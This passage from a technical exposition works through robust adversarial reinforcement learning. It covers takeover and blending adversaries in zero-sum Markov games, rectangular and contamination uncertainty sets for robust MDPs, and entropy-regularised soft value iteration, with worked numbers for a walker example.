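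A linear program with five actions on each side is quick to solve, but Guan and colleagues consider the method infeasible for large games because the number of programs grows with the numbers of states and actions. Littman had already suspected that approximate solutions would be good enough, and suggested exploiting how slowly the stage games change between updates. Guan and colleagues follow a related idea, using softmax policies for most updates and solving linear programs only occasionally.

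### Which route the walker should take

At the ledge L, going ahead is worth 9 and stepping aside is worth −9. With a takeover probability of p = 0.2, the stage game is:

| | Adversary: ahead | Adversary: aside |
|---|---|---|
| Learner: ahead | 9 | 5.4 |
| Learner: aside | −5.4 | −9 |

The top row is better for the learner in both columns, and the right column is better for the adversary in both rows. So the learner goes ahead, the adversary steps aside, and V(L) = 5.4. For general p,

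V(L) = 9(1 − p) − 9p = 9(1 − 2p).

On the path P, going ahead is worth 7.2, while stepping aside leaves the walker at P and is worth 0.9 V(P). The adversary uses its turns to waste time, so

V(P) = 7.2(1 − p) + 0.9p V(P), and therefore V(P) = 7.2(1 − p)/(1 − 0.9p).

At S, the learner heads for the better of the two places and the adversary for the worse:

V(S) = 0.9 [ (1 − p) max(V(L), V(P)) + p min(V(L), V(P)) ].

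| p | V(L) | V(P) | V(S) | Learner's choice at S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7.2 | 8.1 | short |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 7.12 | 6.47 | short |
| 0.2 | 5.4 | 7.02 | 6.03 | long |

At p = 0.1 the ledge route is still slightly better. The routes are equally good when 9(1 − 2p) = 7.2(1 − p)/(1 − 0.9p), which simplifies to 1.8p² − 2.1p + 0.2 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is p ≈ 0.105.

Shapley's iteration converges to the same values. With p = 0.2 and all values starting at 0, V(L) is exact after one sweep, while the successive estimates of V(P) are 5.76, 6.80, 6.98 and 7.02. Each sweep multiplies the error at P by 0.18, well below the contraction bound of 0.9, because the walker stays at P only when the adversary takes over.

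Suppose a designer assumes p = 0.1 and so sends the walker over the ledge, with a guaranteed average of 6.47. If p is really 0.2, the adversary can reduce this policy's average to 0.9 × 5.4 = 4.86, so its exploitability in the true game is 6.03 − 4.86 = 1.17. Overestimating p can also lower the average. A walker that takes the long route when there are no takeovers earns 6.48 instead of 8.1.

Random noise produces the wrong action half as often as an adversary with the same takeover probability p. A learner trained with noise at p = 0.2 therefore walks along the ledge, as it would if trained against an adversary at p = 0.1. A learner trained against an adversary at p = 0.2 goes around the ledge instead.

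### Why takeover needs no randomness

Neither player randomises in the two-route problem, although both do in the gust game. The difference lies in the structure of the stage games. Call a stage game separable if its entries have the form

M(a, b) = f(a) + g(b).

The learner then maximises f and the adversary minimises g, whatever the other player does. These actions form a pure saddle point with value max f + min g. Seeing the other player's move first would not change either player's best action.

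A two-by-two table is separable exactly when its two diagonals have the same sum. The table at the ledge is separable because 9 + (−9) and 5.4 + (−5.4) are both 0. The gust game is not, because 3 + 2 is 5 and 0 + 1 is 1. Every separable game has a pure saddle point, but some games that are not separable have one too. If the 0 in the gust game were a 2, the diagonals would sum to 5 and 3, so the game would still not be separable, but flying low against a low gust would be a saddle point.

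With takeover, every stage game is separable. Let Q₀(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P₀(s′ | s, a) V(s′) be the ordinary action value under the guess V. Inserting the takeover formulas for rewards and transitions gives

M(a, b) = (1 − p) Q₀(s, a) + p Q₀(s, b),

so one sweep is

(TV)(s) = (1 − p) max_a Q₀(s, a) + p min_b Q₀(s, b).

Each state now requires a separate maximum and minimum instead of a linear program. Tessler and colleagues use this separation to prove that a takeover game always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They also show that the max-min and the min-max remain equal when both players must use deterministic policies.

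Under this formula, the learner takes the action with the highest Q₀ in each state, just as it would if no takeover could happen on that step. The probability p affects its choice only through the values of later states. At the ledge, the walker goes ahead for every p, but the danger of the ledge changes its behaviour one step earlier, at S.

Tessler and colleagues solve the game by policy iteration, which updates whole policies instead of values. In each round, they compute the learner's best reply to the current adversary, then shift the adversary's policy a fraction η of the way towards the actions that now look most harmful. Each round multiplies the distance to the min-max value by at most 1 − η + γη. With γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.9 for a full update (η = 1) and 0.99 for η = 0.1. Because the stage games are separable, finding the harmful actions takes only a minimisation. In a general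 Markov game, the same step would require solving a matrix game in every state.

When both players are neural networks, the share of training each gets can affect performance, even if the order of play makes no difference in theory. In experiments on simulated robots, Tessler and colleagues normally gave the learner several updates for each update of the adversary. When they reversed the ratio, performance fell, even with takeover. They suggest that the learner may have had too few updates, or that a faster adversary may have driven the pair to a poor solution sooner. Their theorem assumes exact optimisation, so the result does not contradict it, but the theorem is a weak guide to this kind of alternating training.

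### Why blending can need randomness

With blending, the stage game is generally not separable. Tessler and colleagues prove this with their squared-action example, a single-state game in which the learner wants to push hard in either direction. The reward is

((1 − δ)a + δb)².

If the learner commits to a = 1, the adversary answers with b = −1, and the reward is (1 − 2δ)² for δ up to 0.5. No other fixed action does better. If the adversary commits first, its best choice is b = 0, which favors neither direction, and the learner gets (1 − δ)². At δ = 0.25, the learner gets 0.25 by moving first and 0.5625 by moving second, so the order of moves matters a great deal when policies are deterministic.

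Now let the learner choose −1 or 1 by tossing a fair coin. Its average reward is

(1 − δ)² + δ²b²,

because the cross term 2(1 − δ)δab averages to 0. The adversary can do no better than b = 0, so the learner is sure of 0.5625 at δ = 0.25, more than twice what any deterministic policy guarantees. (Tessler and colleagues print b instead of b² in this expression, but their conclusion is right.) Even so, the neural networks in their experiments are deterministic for blending as well as for takeover. They acknowledge that for blending such a search is suboptimal.

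External forces can also produce stage games that are not separable, even when the forces add up in the equations of motion. Suppose a robot is trying to stand still and its reward is −(a + b)², where the learner's force a and the adversary's force b both lie between −1 and 1. The cross term −2ab makes the effect of each force depend on the other. If the adversary commits to a push, the learner can cancel it and get a reward of 0. If the adversary instead picks −1 or 1 with equal probability, the learner's best choice is a = 0, with an average reward of −1. The learner can guarantee at least −1 by always choosing a = 0, so −1 is the value of the game.

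Here the adversary has to randomise and the learner does not, because of the curvature of the reward. When the task is to stand still, the stage-game payoff is concave in the learner's action, so replacing a random force with its average never hurts the learner. When the task is to push hard, the payoff is convex, so a coin toss between two extreme forces does better than their average. Training a deterministic learner is therefore safer in tasks with concave payoffs than in tasks with convex ones.

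### When one side sees the other's action

In board games such as backgammon, the players take turns, and each sees what the other has done. Littman points out that some deterministic policy is then as good as any random one. The value of a state is max_a min_b Q(s, a, b), which an algorithm can find by comparing entries of Q, without solving a linear program.

The robust Markov decision process works the same way, because its adversary has a plan with one response for each of the learner's actions. The gust game has four such plans, and the most harmful one is to send a gust at whichever level the drone chooses. With these plans as columns, the game's value falls from 1.5 to 1, and the learner's optimal policy is to fly high every time.

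*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) uses this order of moves to train a transformer on recorded games. In one of its examples, a safe action is worth 8 and the result of a risky action depends on the adversary's reply. The more harmful reply leads to a state worth 5 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 15 with probability 0.1. The risky action is therefore worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6 in the worst case, so the learner should play safe. An earlier method ignored these probabilities and could overvalue the risky action because of the rare 15. The stage-game formula avoids this error because it averages over next states before either player optimises. In five small artificial games, the corrected method had the highest average worst-case return of the three methods compared.

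An adversary that sees the learner's action can do everything that an adversary without this information can do, so a guarantee against the better-informed adversary also holds against the less-informed one. This makes the turn-based model the cautious choice when nobody knows how quickly a disturbance can react, but it may be too cautious. Wind, for example, does not respond to a command the drone has not yet carried out, and a designer who assumes it does would give up a third of the value in the gust game.

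### Games without a value

Von Neumann's theorem applies to games with finitely many actions. With infinitely many, the max-min can be lower than the min-max even when both players may randomise. Suppose each player names a whole number, and the player with the larger number wins 1 from the other. For any distribution the learner chooses, the adversary can name a number large enough to win with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The learner can do the same for any distribution the adversary chooses. The max-min is therefore −1 and the min-max is 1, where both values are limits that the players can approach but not reach.

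Torques and forces have limits, which rules out this escape to infinity, but sudden jumps in the payoff can also make the order of moves matter. In 1957, Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1. The learner loses 1 if the adversary's number is larger than its own by less than a half, gets 0 if the numbers are equal or the adversary's is larger by exactly a half, and wins 1 otherwise. The learner can guarantee itself at most 1/3, but the adversary cannot hold it below 3/7. Tessler and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the action sets are closed and bounded and that rewards and transition probabilities change continuously with the actions. A reward that jumps when a robot's foot clears a step by a millimetre could violate the continuity assumption, although random variation in the movement would usually smooth out the jump.

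Restricting the policies can open a gap between the max-min and min-max values, even in a very small game. If the learner in the gust game may use only deterministic policies, the most it can guarantee is 1. An adversary that may randomise still cannot hold the learner's payoff below 1.5, because the learner can reply to any fixed mixture with the better of its two actions. If the learner must instead give each action a probability of at least 0.3, the game still has a value, which is 1.4. This is because any mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted, whereas a mixture of two deterministic policies is usually not deterministic.

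Policy classes defined by neural networks often fail to meet this condition. A network of fixed size may be able to represent two policies but not a mixture of them, and because the same weights determine the actions in every state, it cannot change its actions in one state independently of the others. The max-min over such a class is still the best guarantee that any policy in the class can achieve. The min-max may be higher, so a designer who estimates the guarantee by training learners against a fixed adversary can overstate it. In the gust game with a deterministic learner, that estimate would be 1.5, while the true guarantee is 1.

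## Which environments the adversary stands for

A designer trains a walker against takeovers because the real environment may differ from the simulator in some unknown way, not because anyone is expected to seize the walker's controls. The adversary stands in for the possible differences, and the game determines which differences these are. For each fixed policy ν of the adversary, the learner faces an ordinary environment with the transition function P_ν, which averages over the adversary's actions. The adversary's possible policies therefore define a set of environments. The learner's equilibrium policy guarantees an average return of at least the min-max value in every environment in this set, but not necessarily outside it.

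### From a set of environments to a game

The robust Markov decision process of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui starts from the set instead. The states, actions, rewards and discount factor are those of an ordinary decision process, but an uncertainty set 𝒫 of transition functions replaces the single function P₀. The learner looks for a policy that achieves

max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} V(s; π, P).

The shape of 𝒫 decides whether this problem can be solved state by state. The convenient shape is (s,a)-rectangular: each state s and action a has its own set U(s, a) of distributions over next states, and any combination of choices from these sets belongs to 𝒫. The name comes from the ordinary rectangle, where x and y each have their own interval and no condition links them. The adversary, which this literature often calls nature, can then choose separately for each state and action. One sweep of value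 iteration becomes

(TV)(s) = max_a [ r₀(s, a) + γ min_{q ∈ U(s,a)} Σ_s′ q(s′) V(s′) ].

Under a looser condition, s-rectangularity, the adversary still chooses separately in each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can be linked. Suppose the four payoffs in the gust game are the values of next states. Each gust determines the outcomes of both flying low and flying high, so the gusts and their mixtures form an s-rectangular set, and the value is 1.5. If the adversary could choose a gust separately for each action, the value would drop to 1, as it does against an adversary that sees the drone's choice.

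The set of all P_ν is s-rectangular because ν makes a separate choice in each state. It is also convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, because the adversary may randomise. Conversely, any closed, convex, s-rectangular set defines a zero-sum Markov game in which the adversary's action in state s is to choose the next-state distributions for all the learner's actions there. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that the max-min and the min-max are equal for such sets and that the learner gains nothing by remembering the past. Von Neumann's theorem doesn't give this directly, because the return is not linear in the whole policy or the whole transition function. One of the proofs applies a minimax theorem inside the Bellman equation, where each state's problem is linear in each player's choice.

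Rectangularity also removes the difference between a static adversary and one that picks a new transition function at every step. If the learner's policy depends only on the current state, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The adversary therefore has a best response that makes the same choice every time it returns to a state, and that response is a single transition function in 𝒫.

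### The set behind a takeover

With takeover, the averaged transition function is

P_ν(s′ | s, a) = (1 − p) P₀(s′ | s, a) + p Σ_b ν(b | s) P₀(s′ | s, b).

The first part is the simulator's own dynamics, and the second is a mixture of what the available actions could have produced in the same state. Tessler and colleagues use this set to show that the takeover game is a special case of the robust decision process. (Where rewards depend on actions, the same ν has to generate the perturbed reward. Their formula minimises over dynamics and rewards separately, which would let the adversary combine the reward of one action with the consequences of another.)

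The learner's guarantee also covers the unperturbed environment P₀, even though P₀ usually lies outside this set. This is because an adversary that copies the learner's policy leaves the learner's behaviour unchanged.

In the two-route problem at p = 0.2, the set contains environments in which a walker who goes ahead at the ledge falls with any probability up to 0.2. Whatever the value of p, the set contains no environment in which a walker on the path P falls, because neither action at P leads to the ending worth −10.

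A broader set keeps the same p but drops this restriction:

(1 − p) P₀(s′ | s, a) + p q(s′), where q can be any distribution over states.

This is a contamination set, in which a share p of arbitrary dynamics is mixed into the simulator's dynamics. Viano and colleagues want a policy that is robust over this set, but they solve the takeover game instead because a learner can play it with access only to its own environment.

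The substitution has a price, which they state as an inequality. Every takeover environment belongs to the contamination set. For any learner policy, the minimum over the contamination set is therefore at most the minimum over the takeover set, and maximising over policies preserves the order:

value over the contamination set ≤ value of the takeover game.

The value of the takeover game can be higher than the return in some environment in the contamination set, so it is not a guaranteed lower bound on return across that set.

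### When the adversary can reach everywhere

Suppose that, with probability p = 0.2 at each step, the adversary in the two-route problem can send the walker to the −10 ending from anywhere. That ending is worth 0.9 × (−10) = −9 one step earlier, so

V(L) = 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 9 = 5.4

V(P) = 0.8 × 7.2 − 0.2 × 9 = 3.96

V(S) = 0.8 × 0.9 × 5.4 − 0.2 × 9 ≈ 2.09.

| At p = 0.2 | Takeover | Contamination |
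|---|---|---|
| V(L) | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| V(P) | 7.02 | 3.96 |
| V(S) | 6.03 | 2.09 |
| Learner's choice at S | long | short |

The ledge is now the robust choice, although the adversary acts no more often than before. The long route was attractive because the takeover adversary could do little harm there. The new adversary can do equal harm on both routes, so the larger reward at the end of the short route makes it the better choice. This holds for every p below 1, since V(L) exceeds V(P) by 1.8(1 − p).

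A designer who solves the takeover game gets the long route and a promise of 6.03. Over the contamination set, that policy guarantees only 0.8 × 0.9 × 3.96 − 1.8 ≈ 1.05, about half of what the ledge guarantees. Viano and colleagues also give a bound on the gap between the two values, but it is too loose to help here. With this problem's rewards and discount factor, it comes to about 39,000. The actual gap is 3.94, and no walk earns more than 10 or less than −10. (Their values include entropy bonuses, but these could add at most 6.93.)

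The contamination adversary has an odd general property. If V is the value function, one sweep gives

V(s) = max_a [ r₀(s, a) + γ(1 − p) Σ_s′ P₀(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ] + γp min_s′ V(s′),

and the last term is the same in every state. In a process that never ends, this amounts to adding a constant to every reward, which cannot change the best policy. The learner behaves exactly as it would with no adversary and a discount factor of γ(1 − p), or 0.72 in place of 0.9 when p = 0.2. So the learner becomes more short-sighted, but it has no reason to avoid places where a mistake would be costly, because the adversary can send it to the worst state from anywhere.

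Learning from experience also becomes harder when the adversary can send the agent to states that no action reaches in the simulator. *Policy Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2022) gives a two-step example in which the best first action in the training environment is no longer the robust one if the real environment may divert more than 2 per cent of the probability to other states. Two robust learning methods that gathered experience by acting in the training environment did not find the robust policy in 20,000 interactions, because one of the states that matter never occurs in training. The method that succeeded could sample any state and action in the simulator, including those that ordinary play never reaches.

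### Contamination and the L1 ball

When P₀ is deterministic, the contamination set equals the set of all transition functions within L1 distance 2p of P₀ for every state and action. Viano and colleagues describe the two sets as equal, but they can differ when P₀ is not deterministic. The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

The contamination set always lies inside the ball, because mixing in a share p of q changes P₀ by p(q − P₀), and two distributions are never more than 2 apart. The ball also lies inside the contamination set when P₀ sends the learner to one state with certainty. Any distribution within distance 2p of P₀ must then leave at least 1 − p of the probability on that state, so it has the required form. The two sets therefore coincide in the two-route problem, which is deterministic.

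Let P₀ lead to each of two states with probability 0.5, and let p = 0.1. The distribution (0.4, 0.6) is at distance 0.2, so it is in the ball. But it is not in the contamination set, because every member of that set keeps at least nine tenths of each original probability and so gives each state at least 0.45.

This difference can double the loss in value. Suppose the two next states are equally likely and worth 10 and −10, so the original average is 0. The worst contamination lowers it to −1, while the worst member of the ball lowers it to −2, because the ball lets the adversary move the whole 0.1 of probability from the better state to the worse one. Since the ball contains the contamination set, its value is lower still. The inequality between the two values therefore still holds, and the takeover game is an even more optimistic substitute for the ball.

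Balls of this kind remain among the easiest sets to compute with. To find the worst distribution, the adversary takes probability p from the next states with the highest values and gives it to the one with the lowest. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, 2026) proves that policy iteration solves (s,a)-rectangular problems with L1 balls in strongly polynomial time, meaning the number of arithmetic operations has a polynomial bound that doesn't depend on how large the numbers in the problem are. Earlier results covered only sets that limit the largest change in any single probability. The paper also gives hardness results for other distances, including Euclidean distance.

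### Choosing p

If measurements of the real transition function P₁ exist, there is a simple test for the contamination set. P₁ belongs to it exactly when

P₁(s′ | s, a) ≥ (1 − p) P₀(s′ | s, a) for every s, a and s′.

Suppose a step succeeds with probability 0.9 in the simulator and 0.8 in reality. For the contamination set to include the real environment, p must be at least 1 − 0.8/0.9 = 0.111. The L1 distance is 0.2, so a designer who relied on the L1 ball and set p to half the distance would choose 0.1, which is slightly too small. The gap can be much larger. If the simulator includes a slip with probability 0.01 that never happens in reality, the L1 distance is only 0.02, but the set needs p = 1 to include the real environment. A smaller p may do no harm, since a learner usually does better without the slip, but the formal guarantee then doesn't cover the real environment.

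A takeover set also requires that whatever remains after subtracting (1 − p)P₀ be something the actions in that state can produce. If a stone on the path P gives way one time in a hundred and sends the walker to the −10 ending, the takeover set excludes that environment at every takeover probability.

A designer who has data instead of exact measurements can use statistics to set the size of 𝒫. Suppose a method of building 𝒫 from samples produces a set that contains the true transition function with probability 95 per cent. Then, with at least that probability, the robust policy's true value is at least its computed worst-case value, because a policy cannot do worse in a member of 𝒫 than in the worst member. Grand-Clément sets the proof as an exercise.

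With neither, the designer can solve the game for a range of p and see where the policy changes. In the two-route problem with takeovers, it changes only once, near p = 0.105, so the designer only needs to judge whether takeovers happen on more or fewer than about one step in ten.

External forces make the environment set harder to describe. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training an adversary, as Pinto and colleagues do, is practical for continuous control because the designer doesn't have to specify an uncertainty set, but that the resulting policy has no formal certificate of robustness. The force limit still determines a set of environments, but the designer doesn't know which ones it contains.

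### Is worst-case planning too cautious?

The usual objection to robust decision processes is that they produce policies designed for environments that will not occur in practice. Rectangularity makes this problem worse because it lets the adversary combine the worst features of different environments, even when those features could never occur together.

Suppose a robot has to cross a hill. Climbing uses 2 units of charge if the robot is light and 6 if it is heavy, while the windy descent uses 6 if it is light and 2 if it is heavy. The crossing therefore uses 8 units at either weight. A rectangular adversary makes the robot heavy on the way up and light on the way down, for a total of 12. If a level detour uses 10, the robust planner takes the detour, although a robot of either weight would use less charge crossing the hill.

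The obvious alternative is a coupled set, which keeps the link between states. The benchmark of Zouitine and colleagues uses coupled sets, since one torso mass affects the robot's movements in every state. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a similar approach to uncertain rewards, so that the adversary cannot set every state's reward to its worst value at once.

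Grand-Clément presents a proof that, for general convex sets, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for all cases. In the proof, a traveller moves among n towns joined by one-way roads, earns 1 on each visit home and has no decisions to make. The adversary chooses the probabilities of taking each road, but the probabilities of entering each town must also sum to 1, so it cannot choose them for each town independently. The adversary lowers the return by delaying each visit home. The average delay cannot exceed n steps, and the worst-case return equals its lower limit of 1/(1 − γⁿ) exactly when some round trip visits every town once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard, and computing the worst-case return would solve it.

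Recent work therefore often returns to rectangular uncertainty sets. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) assumes s-rectangularity throughout. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) starts from coupled sets and encloses them in a range of rectangular ones. The larger sets give the adversary more options, which can lower the robust value but never raise it. The guarantee still holds for the coupled set, but some of the caution returns, as with the robot that avoids the hill.

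Coupling also makes memory useful. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, after which the learner returns to the start. The learner doesn't know which action leads to the good state, but it is always the same one. Without memory, the best policy is to choose at random every time, which guarantees an expected return of 2.37 at γ = 0.9. A learner that chooses at random the first time and remembers where that action led gets an expected return of 4.29. If the adversary could reassign the actions at every step, memory would not help. Treating an unknown but constant mass as if it could change at any moment therefore ignores what the learner could find out by observing.

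Another reply is to limit how often the adversary can act. Grand-Clément's classes of non-rectangular sets include one, named after the saying that lightning does not strike twice, in which the dynamics can depart from their nominal values only a limited number of times. Such a game can be solved by adding the number of remaining strikes to the state. If the adversary in the two-route problem with takeovers at p = 0.2 can interfere at most once, and may decline its turn, the value at S rises from 6.03 to 6.35. This is because the adversary can no longer waste step after step at P and must save its one strike for there. The ledge stays as dangerous as before, since one strike is enough. The limit also changes nothing against the adversary that can send the walker to the −10 ending from anywhere. Such limits help when damage accumulates but do little when a single failure ends the run.

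The simplest remedy is a smaller set, provided the data justify it. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to uncertain action values in learning from recorded data. It compares boxes, which let every action's value be low at once, with convex hulls and ellipsoids, which link the values. The aim is to be more cautious where the records are sparse.

Designers can also optimise a blend of nominal and worst-case returns instead of the worst case alone. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) traces such objectives back to 2006. For the walker, the short route has a return of 8.1 without an adversary and 4.86 against takeovers at p = 0.2, while the long route has returns of 6.48 and 6.03. If the worst case has weight w and the nominal case 1 − w, the long route is better once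 w exceeds 0.58. A full average over environments, as in domain randomisation, needs a probability for each, which the designer often lacks.

A robust policy can earn more on average than the policy that was optimal in training. Li, Ren and colleagues found this in their two-step example when they drew perturbations at random from the permitted range, as long as the range was fairly wide.

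## Soft value iteration step by step

An exact sweep for the takeover game needs only a maximum and a minimum in each state, but Viano and colleagues solve the game approximately with soft value iteration. They add an entropy bonus to the learner's return, which replaces the maximum over the learner's actions with a log-sum-exp.

People often soften a game for speed, because a softmax is quicker to compute than the solution of a linear program. Softening doesn't give this speedup for takeovers, because the exact sweep doesn't require solving linear programs.

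A better reason for the entropy bonus here is that it leaves exactly one best distribution over actions in each state. Without it, the walker's two routes are equally good at p ≈ 0.105, so every mixture of them is optimal and an algorithm may return any of these. Viano and colleagues rely on this uniqueness because their algorithm is one step of a method for inferring rewards from demonstrations.

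Softening also makes the solution change gradually. The exact learner switches from the short route to the long one as soon as p passes 0.105, while a soft learner gradually shifts its probabilities as p rises. *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (2026) softens both the maximum and the minimum in turn-based games, which makes the whole Bellman operator smooth. Viano and colleagues soften only the learner's side, so their adversary still takes an ordinary minimum and its choice can change abruptly.

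### Two meanings of "soft"

Tessler and colleagues also use "soft" for the policy iteration described earlier, but they mean that the adversary's policy takes a partial step η in each round, not that the algorithm uses entropy. They expect smaller steps to make the method less sensitive to errors, but leave the analysis of those errors to future work.

The step size η affects how fast the algorithm converges, but for every η it converges to the exact min-max value. The temperature τ in soft value iteration changes the game itself, so the algorithm converges to a different value, however long it runs. (The word has a further use in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023), where a penalty on the adversary's changes to the dynamics replaces a strict limit.)

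### Adding entropy to the return

For a learner policy π and an adversary policy ν, define the soft return as

F(s; π, ν) = E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t, b_t) + τ H(π(· | s_t)) ) ], with s₀ = s.

The entropy bonus depends on the learner's policy in the current state, so the learner receives it even on steps when the adversary takes over. The adversary gets no bonus for its own randomness. It tries to make F small, so it works against both the learner's reward and the learner's entropy bonus.

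Separating the first step from the rest gives a recursion:

F(s; π, ν) = Σ_a,b π(a | s) ν(b | s) [ r(s, a, b) − τ log π(a | s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, b) F(s′; π, ν) ].

Now suppose that V(s′) is the current estimate of the soft value of each next state. The stage game has the entries

Q(s, a, b) = r(s, a, b) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′),

and the new estimate for s is

V(s) = max_π min_ν Σ_a,b π(a | s) ν(b | s) [ Q(s, a, b) − τ log π(a | s) ].

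Viano and colleagues next move the minimum inside the sum over the learner's actions. With m(s, a) = min_b Q(s, a, b), this leaves

V(s) = max_π Σ_a π(a | s) [ m(s, a) − τ log π(a | s) ].

The adversary has disappeared from the formula, and what remains is the problem of one player with payoffs m(s, a) and an entropy bonus. Its solution is the softmax policy, and its maximum is the log-sum-exp:

V(s) = τ log Σ_a exp( m(s, a)/τ ).

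The published algorithm has no temperature parameter, which amounts to τ = 1. Dividing all rewards by τ, running the algorithm and multiplying the resulting values by τ gives the solution at any other temperature τ. For example, a temperature of 0.1 is equivalent to a temperature of 1 with rewards ten times as large.

### Moving the minimum inside the sum

The step that removes the adversary needs a justification. For any learner policy,

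Σ_a π(a | s) min_b Q(s, a, b) ≤ min_b Σ_a π(a | s) Q(s, a, b).

On the right, the adversary picks one b to do well against the learner's whole distribution. On the left, it picks a separate b for each a, as if it had seen the learner's action first, which can help it. In the gust game, the same step would lower the value from 1.5 to 1 as τ goes to 0.

Viano and colleagues write the step as an equality without stating the condition that makes it one. In the takeover game, the condition holds because the stage game is separable:

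Q(s, a, b) = (1 − p) Q₀(s, a) + p Q₀(s, b).

Seeing a would therefore not change the adversary's choice, and the two sides of the inequality are equal.

To find the adversary's policy, Viano and colleagues reverse the order of optimisation. The learner now gives its best soft reply to each b, and the adversary chooses the b with the smallest

τ log Σ_a exp( Q(s, a, b)/τ ).

In this calculation, the learner has the advantage of seeing b. This advantage is again harmless with takeovers, because the expression equals p Q₀(s, b) plus a term that doesn't depend on b. The adversary therefore plays the action with the lowest Q₀.

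Putting the separated entries into the update gives one sweep as

(T_τ V)(s) = τ log Σ_a exp( (1 − p) Q₀(s, a)/τ ) + p min_b Q₀(s, b).

As τ goes to 0, the formula becomes the exact sweep. The learner's probabilities are proportional to exp((1 − p)Q₀(s, a)/τ), so it behaves like a softmax player at temperature τ/(1 − p). At p = 0.2, τ = 1 gives an effective temperature of 1.25. Raising p without lowering τ makes the learner more random, because its choices take effect less often while the bonus stays the same.

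### The algorithm

The algorithm below adds a temperature and an explicit stopping rule to Viano and colleagues' version, which runs until convergence. Terminal states keep fixed values and have no entropy bonus.

```
choose a temperature τ and a tolerance ε
set V(s) = 0 for every state that is not an end state
repeat
    for every state s that is not an end state
        for every pair of actions a, b
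            Q(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a,b) V(s′)
        for every action a
            m(s,a) = min over b of Q(s,a,b)
        Vnew(s) = τ log Σ_a exp(m(s,a)/τ)
    change = largest |Vnew(s) − V(s)| over all s
    V = Vnew
until γ · change / (1 − γ) ≤ ε
compute Q and m once more from the final V
learner:   π(a|s) = exp(m(s,a)/τ) / Σ_a′ exp(m(s,a′)/τ)
adversary: in s, play the b with the smallest τ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a,b)/τ)
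```

(In the box that sets out their algorithm, Viano and colleagues leave out the exponential in the denominator of the learner's policy. Their derivation includes it.)

Once the values have converged, the denominator of the softmax is exp(V(s)/τ), so the learner's policy can be written as π(a | s) = exp((m(s, a) − V(s))/τ). *Relu and softplus neural nets as zero-sum turn-based games* (2025) gives the same form for the maximising player in a turn-based game.

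With |S| states and |A| actions for each player, the sweep computes |S||A|² joint action values. Each is an average over up to |S| next states, so the sweep takes at most on the order of |S|²|A|² operations. The separated formula produces the same V and reduces this to |S|²|A|, since only the values Q₀(s, a) require an average. On a ten-by-ten grid with four moves, the joint version computes 1,600 action values per sweep and the separated version computes 400. The separated version also needs less memory.

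The algorithm adapts the two-player soft Q-learning of Grau-Moya and colleagues, in which each player has a temperature. Their method replaces the minimum over the adversary's actions with a log-sum-exp. As the adversary's temperature goes to 0, the log-sum-exp becomes min_b Q(s, a, b), which gives the update above. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) also applies value iteration to Markov games with entropy for both players, where the stage games need not be separable.

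### Why the sweeps converge

The operator T_τ is a contraction with the same factor γ as the exact sweep. As in the proof for Shapley's iteration, if two guesses V and W differ by at most δ in every state, their entries Q(s, a, b) differ by at most γδ. The minimum over b then differs by at most γδ.

It remains to check the log-sum-exp. Adding a constant c to every entry adds exactly c to the result:

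τ log Σ_a exp( (m(s, a) + c)/τ ) = τ log[ exp(c/τ) Σ_a exp( m(s, a)/τ ) ] = c + τ log Σ_a exp( m(s, a)/τ ).

Raising any single entry never lowers the result. So if no entry rises by more than γδ, the log-sum-exp rises by at most γδ, and the same holds for a fall. Hence

‖T_τ V − T_τ W‖ ≤ γ ‖V − W‖.

By Banach's theorem, soft value iteration then converges to a unique soft value V_τ from any starting guess. The contraction factor doesn't depend on the temperature τ, so the guaranteed speed of convergence is the same at every τ.

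Grau-Moya and colleagues prove the corresponding result with a temperature for each player. They point out that older general theorems do not cover it directly, because those theorems require rewards that are independent of the policy, and an entropy bonus depends on it. The proof above avoids this problem by maximising over π first, which leaves no policy in the formula.

### The walker at temperature 1

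In the two-route problem with p = 0.2 and τ = 1, softening hardly affects the ledge. As in the exact game, going ahead at L has a worst case of m = 5.4, and stepping aside has m = −9. A learner that stepped aside even occasionally would lose far more than it gained in entropy, so it steps aside with a probability of less than one in a million, and V(L) exceeds 5.4 by the same amount.

The path P is different, because waiting there costs little. Going ahead has m = 5.76 + 0.18 V(P), and waiting has m = 0.9 V(P), so V(P) solves

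V(P) = log( exp(5.76 + 0.18 V(P)) + exp(0.9 V(P)) ).

The solution is 7.775. At this value, going ahead has m = 7.159 and waiting has m = 6.997, a difference of 0.162. The softmax therefore assigns probability 0.54 to going ahead and 0.46 to waiting.

At S, the soft learner takes the long route with probability 0.85, and V(S) = 6.736. The first sweeps, starting from 0, give these values (V(L) is 5.4 from the first sweep on):

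| Sweep | V(P), τ = 1 | V(S), τ = 1 | V(P), τ = 0.1 | V(S), τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.763 | 0.693 | 5.760 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 6.980 | 5.692 | 6.797 | 5.126 |
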